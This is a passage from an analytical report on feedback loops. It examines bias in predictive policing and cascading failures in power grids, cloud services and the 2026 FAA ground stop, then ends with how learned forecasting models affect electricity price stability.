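Unequal reporting is hard to correct because nobody has a complete count of crimes to compare with the records. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's reports with those of similar areas. If an area's reports were unusual, auditors would have a reason to look more closely, but they could not tell from the comparison how many crimes were missing.

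Chapman and colleagues (2022) blamed the forecasting model instead. According to Semsar and colleagues, Chapman's team ran PredPol on three sets of data: crimes scattered evenly at random, the same data with two hotspots added, and real records from Kent in England. Police went to the ten regions with the highest forecasts, and after 48 simulated days the hotspots were clearer in all three datasets. When Chapman's team removed the feedback from the random data, no hotspots formed. Semsar and colleagues object that this changed the data, not the model. They also note that sending police to only ten regions would create hotspots even if the model ranked every region equally. The experiment shows that the hotspots in the random data needed feedback, but it doesn't separate the model's contribution from that of the patrol rule.

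How much a patrol loop can distort forecasts depends on the share of crime records that come from patrols. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) estimates that victims or witnesses report roughly 80% of the crimes that reach the police, and officers on the scene roughly 6%. In the earlier example of two districts with crime rates of 10% and 30%, the first should get 25% of patrols. If 6% of records come from patrols and the rest are accurate reports, it gets about 24%. For crime as a whole, unequal reporting therefore probably distorts forecasts more than patrols do. That conclusion does not extend to drug possession and other offences with no victim to call the police.

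Policing can also affect how much crime people report, which is another way a feedback loop can form. *Human in the Loop*, a doctoral dissertation by Isaac (2018), the co-author of the Oakland study, cites a study by Levitt of 26 large American cities. Levitt's study associated 10% more officers per head with 1.54% more reporting of household larcenies. If that figure also held between districts, and a department sent patrols in proportion to reports, a district with twice the crime would end up with about 2.3 times the patrols, which is a mild distortion. Policing can also reduce reporting. Isaac cites research that found a net loss of 22,200 emergency calls from minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude.

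### Baltimore against the older method

Most simulations test forecasting software alone, although a department without it would still have to decide where to patrol. Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, the older practice of mapping recent crimes and patrolling where they are densest. They drew the maps with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each past crime and adds the bumps together. One version used the latest month of crimes, and the other used a longer history to match the data PredPol received.

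The researchers simulated 300 days in Baltimore, starting on 1 January 2019, with real crime records. They tried eight settings, which varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes included (all crimes or only aggravated assaults) and reporting by residents (none, or a 40% chance that each crime would be reported). They ran each setting 20 times and averaged the results. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, two had a 75% chance and three had an 87.5% chance. Detected and reported crimes went into the records used for the next day's forecast.

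PredPol had the highest average accuracy, meaning the share of all crimes that officers detected, in seven of the eight settings. It was ahead in four settings on the first day, but by the last day the long-history map was ahead in six.

The researchers measured fairness in three ways: how unevenly patrols were spread over neighbourhoods, how far Black and White neighbourhoods differed in their average share of police, and how far they differed in that share relative to crime. On every measure, PredPol did best on average in at least five settings, but its results also got worse in more settings than the monthly map's did.

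| Number of settings, out of eight, in which the measure worsened | PredPol | Monthly map | Long-history map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness between neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |

PredPol's bias also grew fastest in most settings on the measures of unevenness and on the racial gap relative to crime. However, the racial gap in share of police changed fastest under the monthly map in five settings. PredPol therefore started with less bias, but its bias usually grew faster. Semsar and colleagues suspect that a longer simulation could change the ranking, but they did not run one because it would have been hard to separate the effects of feedback from changes in crime itself.

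The direction of the bias depended on the data. Patrols moved towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol trained on aggravated assaults, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when it trained on all crimes. Also with this data on all crimes, most of the places that repeatedly got a larger share of police than of crime were White, including Mount Vernon and Canton. So the Oakland result on drug arrests doesn't hold for every city and type of crime.

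The bias also did not grow steadily, although it tends to in a model with fixed crime rates. A run of reports from a new area could draw patrols away from the old one. In some settings the racial gap shrank because patrols were moving from one group's neighbourhoods towards the other's. The researchers expect such a gap to close and then reopen in the opposite direction.

Several assumptions limit these results. The simulation treats the police database as a complete list of crimes, so a method can score well by following past recording habits. It also gives every crime the same chance of being reported, which leaves out the differences in reporting rates that Akpinar and colleagues studied in Bogotá. Simulated officers detect crimes but don't prevent any.

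### The Los Angeles trial

Between November 2011 and January 2013, three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department took part in a randomized trial. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 by 500 feet, targeting burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Supervisors encouraged them to spend their spare patrol time in the boxes. On randomly chosen days the boxes came from PredPol's algorithm, and on the others from a police analyst. Officers were not told which.

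Mohler and colleagues published the crime results in 2015, and *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) restates them. At the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts'. Only the 7.4% fall was statistically significant. Brantingham and colleagues write in their introduction that the algorithm doubled the amount of crime prevented, but later concede that the estimates are too imprecise to show that it outperformed the analysts.

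Brantingham and colleagues tested whether the algorithm changed who was arrested. The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between days when officers used the algorithm's maps and days when they did not. The p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the maps had no effect, was 0.70 for whole divisions and 0.40 inside the boxes marked on the maps. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but crime was higher in those boxes too. Arrests per crime stayed about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third, Foothill. The researchers acknowledge that they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The comparison also would not detect bias that was equal on both kinds of day.

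Isaac disputed the finding on race. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Isaac had co-written the Oakland study and describes Brantingham as a co-founder of PredPol. He divided the arrests inside the boxes by each group's population and found a significant increase in this rate for Black residents, but not for Latino or White residents. In the Southwest division, the rate for Black residents rose by 122%.

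Adjusting for population cannot change the percentage increase, because a group's population is the same on both kinds of day. The raw count of Black arrests in Southwest also rose by 122%. The difference lies in the significance test. Isaac appears to have applied a test meant for counts to arrest rates per 100,000 residents. Multiplying every number in such a test by ten makes the test statistic ten times larger without adding any evidence, so his significance levels are unreliable. The problem is worst for small groups, such as the Black residents who made up 3.4% of Foothill's population.

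His objection to the choice of outcome was stronger. In the department's arrest data for Foothill, over 41% of arrests were for "quality of life" offences such as loitering and drug possession, and only 10.7% were for property crimes. Most arrests therefore had little to do with the crimes on the maps, which would make any effect of the maps harder to detect. A real difference can also fail to reach statistical significance, especially when some groups have few arrests.

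Neither analysis tests for a long-run feedback loop. The algorithm's maps and the analysts' maps alternated at random from day to day, and incidents from both kinds of day entered the same police records. If patrols on the algorithm's days had skewed those records, the analysts would have worked from skewed records too, so comparing the two kinds of day would have cancelled out much of the effect. A better test would assign whole districts to one method for several years, then compare their patrols with a measure of crime that doesn't come from the police, such as a survey of victims.

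The trial was also short, at 167 to 239 days per division. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from lending to explain why a system can pass an early fairness test and fail later. A bank approves loans at equal rates for two groups, so it would pass an audit of approvals on the first day. But one group defaults more often, so its members' credit scores fall and fewer of them qualify next time.

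Even a longer trial of these maps might have found only a weak loop, because the software learned from types of crime that residents mostly report. Brantingham and colleagues make this point against the Oakland study and say that most place-based systems work the same way. They add that pessimism may be warranted if a department uses arrests or discretionary offences instead. Some departments have done so. According to an account Isaac quotes, police in Kent added nuisance crimes to PredPol in 2013 and found that it predicted those best.

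### When patrols prevent crime

Lum and Isaac, FRA, and Semsar and colleagues all left out deterrence, the main reason for sending patrols to a hotspot. If patrols prevent crimes, that negative feedback could outweigh the positive feedback from officers recording what they see.

The net effect depends on how much crime patrols prevent and how much more of the remaining crime they record. If patrols prevent a fraction d of crimes and increase the share recorded by a factor of m, the number of records changes by a factor of m(1 − d). The two effects balance when d = 1 − 1/m. With the 20% increase that Lum and Isaac assumed, patrols would have to prevent one crime in six to cancel it out. With FRA's fivefold increase in detection, they would have to prevent 80%. If a forecast uses only residents' reports, m is close to 1, so even slight deterrence makes the feedback negative.

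The evidence on how much crime patrols prevent is mixed. Brantingham and colleagues cite hot-spot experiments in which crime stayed lower for some time after officers left and also fell on nearby streets. The 7.4% fall in Los Angeles is an average over three divisions, so it doesn't show how large the effect was inside a box. Isaac describes a randomized trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, in which Hunt and colleagues (2014) found no significant change in property crime. Burglary forecasts could well correct themselves if deterrence is strong, but drug forecasts would do so only if patrols prevented a large share of offences.

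Self-correction can lead a department to withdraw patrols too early. The forecast falls because the patrols are working, but the department may conclude that they are no longer needed, as in the earlier example of forecasts that alternate for ever.

### Systems in use

Police forces adopted these systems well before anyone had studied their long-run effects. Isaac cites a 2016 survey by Robinson and Koepke in which more than 30 of the 50 largest American police forces had deployed predictive software or were exploring it. Baltimore began using such models around 2018, and Semsar and colleagues report that its police now use more AI tools. In 2022, FRA found that the Dutch police were using a system called CAS nationwide. It divides the map into squares of 125 by 125 metres and colours them by risk. Precobs, a German program widespread in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, looks for burglaries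 likely to lead to others nearby.

Officers don't always trust the forecasts. Police in Burbank, California, adopted PredPol in 2014, and in a 2016 survey 75% of officers there described their morale as low or extremely low, with the software among the main reasons. Isaac reports that they complained of being sent to obvious places such as shopping centres, and sometimes to the area around a police station after a surge of reports there. They had to spend 45 minutes in each of three forecast boxes. Officers who distrust a forecast might break a feedback loop by going elsewhere, but a rule that fixes their time in each box makes that harder.

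Other systems rank people instead of places. In late 2013, a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent criminal record, to warn him against committing further crimes. Lum and Isaac report that he was one of about 400 people on the department's "heat list", which used location and arrest data to forecast who might become involved in violence. Saunders and colleagues (2016), whose evaluation Isaac summarizes, found that the list did not reduce homicides beyond a decline that had already begun, and that officers often used it to find leads in unsolved shootings.

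That use could create a feedback loop. A person on the list becomes more likely to attract police attention, and any resulting arrest enters the data and raises the person's risk in the next forecast. Residents' reports would do less to correct this loop than they do for burglary maps, since the list drew on arrests. The evaluation supports the first step, increased police attention, but did not measure whether people's scores rose as a result.

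The Dutch government discontinued SyRI, a system for finding people at risk of committing welfare, tax or labour fraud, after a court ruled in 2020 that it violated the right to privacy. The ruling did not depend on evidence of a feedback loop.

*Feedback Loops in AI-Based Decision-Aid Systems*, a master's thesis, describes feedback loops as under-explored outside predictive policing and models how they could amplify bias in other police tools. Programs that draft police reports could create such a loop. If an error in a draft's wording made a certain offence more likely to be recorded, a later model trained on those records could make inaccurate predictions. This remains a hypothesis, and testing it would require comparing drafts with the reports officers finally filed and with independent evidence such as video.

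None of the studies of Los Angeles, Shreveport or Chicago measured a runaway feedback loop in a deployed system. Isaac came closest to checking whether software had changed the records. He applied a digit-based test for manipulated figures to property-crime reports from the three Los Angeles divisions and found no significant difference during the trial in any of them. Irregularities increased in North Hollywood afterwards, but the trend was significant only at the 10% level, and manipulated figures would be a different problem from a patrol feedback loop.

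To measure the feedback loop itself, researchers would need to know where officers went, whether officers discovered each incident or residents reported it, and how the forecasts changed over several rounds of retraining. They would also need an independent estimate of crime in each district. The Markup found that the companies that make the software have not released their raw data, so few outsiders have been able to try.

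## How failures spread through power and communication networks

Failures in power grids and data networks can spread much faster than errors in crime records, because one component's failure can change the load on its neighbours within a fraction of a second. The best-documented failures of this kind had ordinary causes, such as overgrown trees, wrong settings and software bugs, and no investigator has found that AI contributed to them.

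### One line after another

Electricity divides among all the routes open to it, so when a line disconnects, its flow moves to other lines at once. Suppose three identical lines run side by side and can each carry 100 megawatts. If each is carrying 60 and one trips (a protective switch disconnects it), the other two carry 90 each and stay in service. If each is carrying 70, only 10 megawatts more, the remaining two have to carry 105 each. One of them overheats and trips, which leaves 210 megawatts on the last line, and that trips too.

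Grid operators therefore try to run the network so it can survive the loss of any single component. This is harder than in the example, because flows in a real grid divide unevenly and the overload may appear on a line far from the one that failed.

*A Branching Process Approximation to Cascading Load-Dependent System Failure* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2004) models such cascades without representing the grid's layout. Each failure causes a random number of further failures, λ on average. When λ is below 1, a cascade that starts with one failure has an expected total of 1/(1 − λ) failures, including the first. The same formula gives the total error in a feedback loop with constant gain. The expected total is 2 failures when λ = 0.5 and 20 when λ = 0.95.

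These averages hide most of what matters to an operator. If the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice when many components each have a small chance of failing, the totals vary as follows:

| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Average total, including the first failure | 2 | 20 |
| Cascades that stop at the first failure | 61% | 39% |
| Cascades that stop at one or two failures | 79% | 53% |
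| Cascades of more than 100 failures | practically none | about 4% |

Even at λ = 0.95, more than half of all disturbances end after one or two failures. An operator who has seen ten disturbances has about a two-in-three chance of never having seen a cascade of more than 100 failures, and could easily conclude that the grid is safe. At λ = 1, the average total number of failures is infinite, and a cascade 100 times as large is only about ten times as rare. Above 1, some cascades stop only when the grid runs out of components.

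The model's weakest assumption is that λ is constant. Each line that trips leaves fewer lines to share the flow, so later failures should spread more easily than early ones. Dobson later estimated λ from an American utility's outage records and found that it rose as cascades went on. The model also leaves out operators, who may have an hour to act before a slow cascade speeds up.

### Ohio, August 2003

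The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in Ontario and eight American states. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada*, traced it to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid.

A generating unit near Cleveland tripped at 1:31 p.m., which left the area more dependent on power from elsewhere. At 2:14 p.m. FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing an event, and new inputs piled up. The server running the software failed at 2:41. Its programs, including the stalled one, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Switching servers protected against hardware failure, but here it carried the software fault to the backup.

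FirstEnergy's operators received no alarms, and for more than an hour they didn't realise that their alarm system had failed. Staff at other control rooms phoned to report signs of trouble, but the operators in Ohio saw little on their own screens to support these reports. The regional coordinator, which monitored the wider grid, couldn't use its own analysis tool for much of the afternoon, partly because an analyst had forgotten to switch the tool's automatic trigger back on.

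Between 3:05 and 3:42 p.m., three 345-kilovolt lines sagged into trees and tripped. They were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their rated loads respectively, so none was overloaded, and the task force blamed FirstEnergy for letting the trees grow too tall. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, including smaller 138-kilovolt lines, which began to fail one after another. At 4:05:57 p.m. a fourth large line, Sammis–Star, tripped because of overload. Its high current and low voltage gave its protective relay the same reading as a short circuit would.

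The cascade then spread beyond Ohio. Within about seven minutes, more than 500 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. λ would have to be very different for the first hour of the event and the last seven minutes.

The task force concluded that operators could have prevented the wider blackout by disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of customers around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line tripped. They had an hour to do it. The alarm failure removed the negative feedback that the operators were there to provide, though it didn't overload any lines itself. But working alarms might not have been enough. The task force also found that FirstEnergy did not understand how weak its system was, so its operators might still have hesitated to cut off a city.

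### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

In the blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, each failure raised the voltage, whereas in Ohio each failure had put more load on other lines. An expert panel appointed by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set out the sequence in *Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025).

The explanation depends on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's flow that moves back and forth without delivering energy. Equipment that supplies reactive power, such as a lightly loaded transmission line, raises the local voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so a plant that halved its output also halved its downward pull on the voltage, even if the voltage was already too high.

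Twice in the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage swung back and forth across the grid. Operators damped the swings by reducing exports to France and connecting more lines within Spain. These measures also raised the voltage, because the same flow was spread over more lines and each was more lightly loaded.

Shortly after 12:32 p.m. the voltage began to climb. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting about 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later, solar plants in Badajoz disconnected, removing more than 700 megawatts, and wind and solar plants in several other provinces followed within two seconds. A plant that disconnects stops absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage for the remaining plants and brought more of them to the level at which their protection disconnects them. By 12:33:24, both countries' grids had collapsed.

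This cascade was also a feedback loop, because each disconnection raised the voltage and so caused the next. The loop ran away, and it ended because hardly any generation was left to disconnect. The panel described the blackout as the first in continental Europe's shared grid to involve cascading disconnections with rising voltage.

The emergency defences were designed to correct falling frequency rather than rising voltage. When a grid loses generation, its frequency falls, and automatic switches disconnect customers to restore the balance, as they did on 28 April. Disconnecting customers is negative feedback on frequency, but it also leaves the lines more lightly loaded, which pushes voltage further up. An engineer who checked only the frequency loop would have found it correctly designed.

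The panel attributed the blackout to a combination of the earlier swings, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, and the speed at which plants cut their output or disconnected. The sequence it described suggests that the plants' control settings mattered at least as much as the amount of solar power in the grid, which was the focus of public argument after the blackout. A solar plant can help to hold the voltage steady if its operator sets it up to do so.

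### Overloads that outlast their cause

When an overloaded power line trips, the overload on that line ends, but a computer network can stay overloaded for hours after the original cause is gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*. A trigger, such as a brief loss of connection, overloads the system, and a sustaining effect, usually a positive feedback loop, keeps it overloaded. The most common example is the retry storm, in which overload makes requests time out, programs resend them, and the repeated requests keep the system overloaded.

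Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second, in order of arrival, and users send 800 new ones a second. If an answer takes longer than two seconds, the user's program abandons that attempt and sends the request again, up to twice. The server cannot detect which requests have been abandoned, so it processes those too.

If the server freezes for one second, 800 requests pile up. None of them waits long enough to time out. Once the server is running again, it has spare capacity for 200 requests a second, so it clears the queue in four seconds.

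If the server freezes for five seconds, 7,200 requests pile up: 4,000 originals, 2,400 first repeats and 800 second repeats. A new request then has to wait more than seven seconds, so it times out, and so do both of its repeats. Users are therefore sending 2,400 attempts a second to a server that can answer 1,000. The server runs at full capacity, but every answer arrives too late to be useful, and the queue keeps growing even though the original fault is over.

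Because programs stop after two repeats, the loop levels off at 2,400 attempts a second. Before the freeze, the server comfortably handled 800 new requests a second, but now the queue shrinks only if they fall below 333, because each one arrives three times. Cutting demand by a quarter, to 600, would still leave 1,800 attempts a second.

Bronson and colleagues call a system vulnerable when it works normally but a large enough trigger would tip it into this state. The server above is vulnerable whenever demand is between 333 and 1,000 requests a second. Companies often deliberately run their systems in that range, because staying below it would require paying for machines that sit mostly idle. The researchers regard the sustaining loop as the real cause of such an outage, since many different triggers can start it and fixing one leaves the others. Limits on retries weaken the loop itself.

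In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues collected 22 metastable failures from 11 organisations and found that retries helped to sustain more than half of them. They also classed at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud business over a decade as metastable. Their cases came largely from incident reports that companies chose to publish, so these proportions may not hold for outages in general.

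### Amazon's two failures in one night

Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing to a large part of the internet, had an outage on 19 and 20 October 2025. The outage began with a fault in automation and continued as something closer to a retry storm. The company published the details in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025).

Programs find DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, by looking up its name in a directory of network addresses. Amazon updates the directory automatically. One program writes plans for which addresses to list, and three independent copies of another program put the plans into effect. That night, one copy was unusually slow. It checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but before it applied the plan, a second copy installed a later one. The second copy then deleted outdated plans, including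 the one the slow copy had just put into effect. This left the directory entry empty, and the automation could not repair it.

This outage came from a timing fault, not from an error growing around a loop. A program acted on a check that had gone out of date, which could happen because Amazon kept three copies of the program for safety. From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs could not find the database. Engineers restored the addresses by hand at 2:25 a.m., two hours and 37 minutes later.

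Many customers' problems continued long after that. Amazon's service for renting virtual computers keeps track of its physical machines through short leases, and renewing them depended on the database. Leases ran out across the region during the outage. When the database came back, the management software had so many leases to renew at once that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Amazon called this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. they began to restrict incoming work and restart some of the management machines, and by 5:28 a.m. all the leases were in place.

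Those three hours fit the metastable pattern well, because the trigger was gone and progress resumed only after engineers cut the load. The rest of the delay fits the pattern only partly. A backlog of network settings built up, so newly started computers often had no working connection. Automatic health checks took these computers out of service and then put them back, which added load to the checking system until engineers switched off the automatic removals at 9:36 a.m. Customers could start new computers normally again at 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours after the database had returned. If Amazon had corrected only the timing fault afterwards, the next trigger could have led to the same slow recovery.

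### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

On a Friday in November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide. The trouble began around 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, and flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. According to FAA figures reported by MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, the agency's telecommunications network was receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Even this low rate made older equipment unstable. Radio and radar feeds became unreliable at 17 of the 22 en route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude, and at several facilities that handle approaches to airports.

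Some radios and radar still worked, and controllers used them to land the aircraft in the air safely. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* puts the number of those aircraft at about 3,500. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop.

The flood started after L3Harris, the contractor that owns and operates the network, installed a new device at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, while replacing a copper line with optical fibre. The device connects older parts of the network to newer ones. A radar site in Amarillo, Texas, which had received similar equipment about three weeks earlier, also appeared to be sending excess traffic. The parties agree on this account but disagree about the cause.

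Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, blamed the installation. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes his testimony to Congress on 1 December, which drew on a preliminary analysis. A technician had tried and failed to install the device on 21 October. When he came back on 13 November, he had trouble again because the main fibre line had a fault he didn't know about. He "ultimately forced it through", Bedford said, which set off a flood of signals over a backup copper line.

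Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, put more emphasis on how L3Harris had set up the device. He told senators the next day that its configuration had caused "overloading and looping of data", according to *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*, an Associated Press story carried by KSL. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* adds that he considered the device itself sound and asked his department's inspector general to investigate both L3Harris's management of the network and the FAA's supervision of it.

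L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent change from copper to fibre. The company had asked the router's manufacturer to modify its software, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the maker of the new device, denied that its product had failed. Its chief executive told the trade magazine CRN that the device was not a router and had worked as configured (Burke, 2026, *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked 'As Configured'*). He added that someone had enabled multicasting, which sends one message to many recipients and wasn't needed for this job. Hewlett Packard Enterprise also denied being the manufacturer that L3Harris had asked for new software (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*).

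These accounts differ more about blame than about what happened. An unneeded multicasting feature, a hidden fault in the fibre and an older router that handled the resulting messages badly could all have contributed, but nobody has confirmed that combination. Everyone offering an explanation also has a stake in which one is accepted. L3Harris and Hewlett Packard Enterprise have contracts and reputations to protect, and Duffy was asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control.

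The recovery is better evidence than the testimony. L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and Amarillo, and the FAA says that this stabilised the network. In a metastable failure, the rest of the network would have kept overloading itself after those sites were blocked, as the server in the retry example did after its freeze. The flood therefore seems to have needed a continuing source at one or both sites, which is evidence against a loop that sustained itself elsewhere in the network. It doesn't rule out the looping data Duffy described, because blocking El Dorado would have broken any loop that passed through it. Technicians also disabled the broadcasting function on about 60 similar devices. The FAA describes this as a precaution, but it may have helped if it came before the network settled.

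AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington asked why one installation had caused so much trouble when 68 earlier ones had not. Those 68 are weak evidence of safety. Even if one installation in 50 caused such trouble, there would be about a one-in-four chance of completing 68 without any. FedScoop reports that the FAA's plans involve more than 3,600 of these conversions. Duffy said his department had expected work at such a remote site to have little or no effect on national air traffic, but the effect depended on the site's network connections rather than its location. Controllers reported trouble on their backup lines as well as their main ones, so the backups were not independent of the fault.

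### AI and the other outages that week

The FAA was also introducing SMART, an AI-based system that analyses flight schedules, weather and other data and recommends ways to manage traffic. Ortutay and Funk (2026) reported in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* that transportation officials and the company that designed SMART all denied any link to the ground stop. They had obvious reasons to deny it, but L3Harris and Hewlett Packard Enterprise would have gained from blaming someone else's software, and neither mentioned SMART in its explanation. SMART also only makes recommendations, which people pass on to controllers, and these would not explain a flood of connection attempts from two remote sites.

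Microsoft's email had failed earlier that week, and outages at JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) followed within days of the ground stop. *‘It’s not fine’*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports only brief explanations from most of the organisations. Microsoft said a hidden defect had overwhelmed servers under certain loads. JPMorgan blamed an internal software bug, Apple an internal update, and the NSA scheduled maintenance on a classified network that has no connection to the public internet. The article gives no cause for Marriott's outage.

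T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, told the newspaper that so many failures in a week were too improbable to be a coincidence, and suggested a shared supplier, update or dependency, possibly AI. He did not say how often large organisations have outages in an ordinary week, which his argument depends on. After a nationwide ground stop, reporters would also be more likely to cover outages they might otherwise have ignored. Senator Mark Warner proposed a more specific common cause. He suggested that AI finds security flaws so quickly that organisations have to patch many systems at once, and that these hurried patches cause failures. Apple's update and the NSA's maintenance are consistent with this explanation, but neither organisation said that a newly found security flaw had prompted the work.

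## What learning software adds to infrastructure control

None of the blackouts and network failures above needed a model that learns from data. Power companies use such models, and their effect depends on whether they forecast, advise an operator or control equipment directly.

Operators' own accounts are mostly about the first two. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, lists current and possible uses that include decision support, in which software gives control-room staff recommendations at critical moments. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents two tools from an American national laboratory, a language model for grid work called eGridGPT and a program that interprets alarms, and lists helping operators among their main purposes. Some of the interest has not yet led to use. The American Public Power Association quotes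 a white paper that says the growing mental demands of the control room lead many to "consider" AI.

These documents are poor evidence of how often utilities let a learned model act on equipment without approval. Protective relays have disconnected lines automatically for decades, so even a grid without such models is not under human control from moment to moment. But relays follow fixed rules, which engineers can read and test in advance.

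Learned models may already have more direct influence in electricity markets. Energy traders increasingly use AI, according to *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. In November 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power markets in most of the United States, published its first guidance on the practice. The guidance is mainly about market manipulation and recommends back-testing, which means running a trading strategy on past market data. Back-testing is a weak check for feedback because the past prices stay the same whatever the strategy does, like the historical crime records in the Oakland simulation.

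### A price that spoils its own forecast

*Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) analyses what happens when households and businesses pay a price that follows the wholesale market from one interval to the next. Customers don't tell the grid operator in advance how they will respond to the price. The operator therefore has to forecast demand to set the price, which then changes the demand.

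Suppose supply and demand balance at 1,000 megawatts and a price of $50 per megawatt-hour. For each extra dollar, producers offer 20 megawatts more and customers use 10 megawatts less. The operator assumes demand will stay at its level in the last interval and sets the price at which producers would supply that amount.

If a disturbance pushes the price to $60, customers cut their use to 900 megawatts. The operator forecasts 900 for the next interval and sets a price of $45. At $45 customers use 1,050, so the forecast is 150 megawatts too low. The operator then forecasts 1,050 and sets a price of $52.50. At that price customers use 975, so the forecast is 75 megawatts too high, half the previous error. The price soon returns to about $50.

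Now suppose customers cut 24 megawatts for each extra dollar instead of 10. The same disturbance gives forecast errors of 528 and then 634 megawatts, and the price swings ever wider:

| Interval | Price if customers cut 10 MW per dollar | Price if customers cut 24 MW per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60.00 | $60.00 |
| 2 | $45.00 | $38.00 |
| 3 | $52.50 | $64.40 |
| 4 | $48.75 | $32.72 |
| 5 | $50.63 | $70.74 |
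| 6 | $49.69 | $25.12 |

The difference between the two columns comes from the ratio of the customers' response to the producers' response, which is 0.5 in the first and 1.2 in the second. In each interval, the price error changes sign and its size is multiplied by this ratio. This is delayed negative feedback, as with the controller that corrected a room's temperature from an hour-old reading.

Roozbehani and colleagues state the condition in terms of price elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in quantity for a 1% change in price. They use a generalized version that also covers supply and demand curves that aren't straight lines, and take the largest ratio of consumers' elasticity to producers'. Prices can become more volatile as this ratio rises, and the system becomes unstable once the ratio exceeds 1.

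The model leaves out congested power lines and limits on what generators can produce. Real swings would also stop growing at some point, because customers run out of things to switch off and many markets cap prices. The ratio also depends on how many customers pay the real-time price. If the response of 24 megawatts per dollar requires every customer to take part and only a fifth do, the response falls to 4.8 megawatts per dollar, the ratio falls to 0.24, and the swings die out within a few intervals.

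### Better forecasts and faster customers

The operator in this example uses a very crude forecast. Using the average demand over the last two intervals as the forecast instead raises the limit on the ratio from 1 to 2, which is enough for the values in the second column to settle.

A learned model could go further and estimate the customers' response. Let S be the producers' response in megawatts per dollar, C the customers' actual response and E the software's estimate of C. If the software starts from the last interval's demand and adjusts it for the coming price change, each interval multiplies the price error by

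(E − C) / (S + E)

When E = 0, this is the same as the earlier loop. A perfect estimate (E = C) removes the error in one step, but even a poor estimate can shrink it. If S is 20 and C is 24, an estimate of 12 is only half the true value, yet each step still reduces the error to 37.5% of its previous size. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, because an overestimate never makes the error grow, however large E is, while an underestimate does once C exceeds S + 2E.

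Automated devices make the software more likely to underestimate how strongly customers respond to prices. Roozbehani and colleagues expected new demand-response technology (equipment that adjusts a customer's use to the price) and local storage to make demand more elastic, and therefore to make such a market more volatile and possibly unstable. A person might check the electricity price once a day, but a battery controller can respond in every interval. Suppose the software learned its estimate of 12 before customers bought such controllers, and their response then tripled from 24 to 72. The error would now be multiplied by −1.9 in each interval, and prices would swing more and more widely until someone corrected the model or switched off the pricing scheme.

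Batteries can also help if their owners bid them into the wholesale market as producers, because they then add to S instead of C. Raising S from 20 to 30 lowers the original ratio from 1.2 to 0.8, even with the crude forecast. Whether automation destabilizes prices therefore depends on whether it acts as a producer or a consumer, and on whether the operator's forecasts account for it.

### Devices that move together

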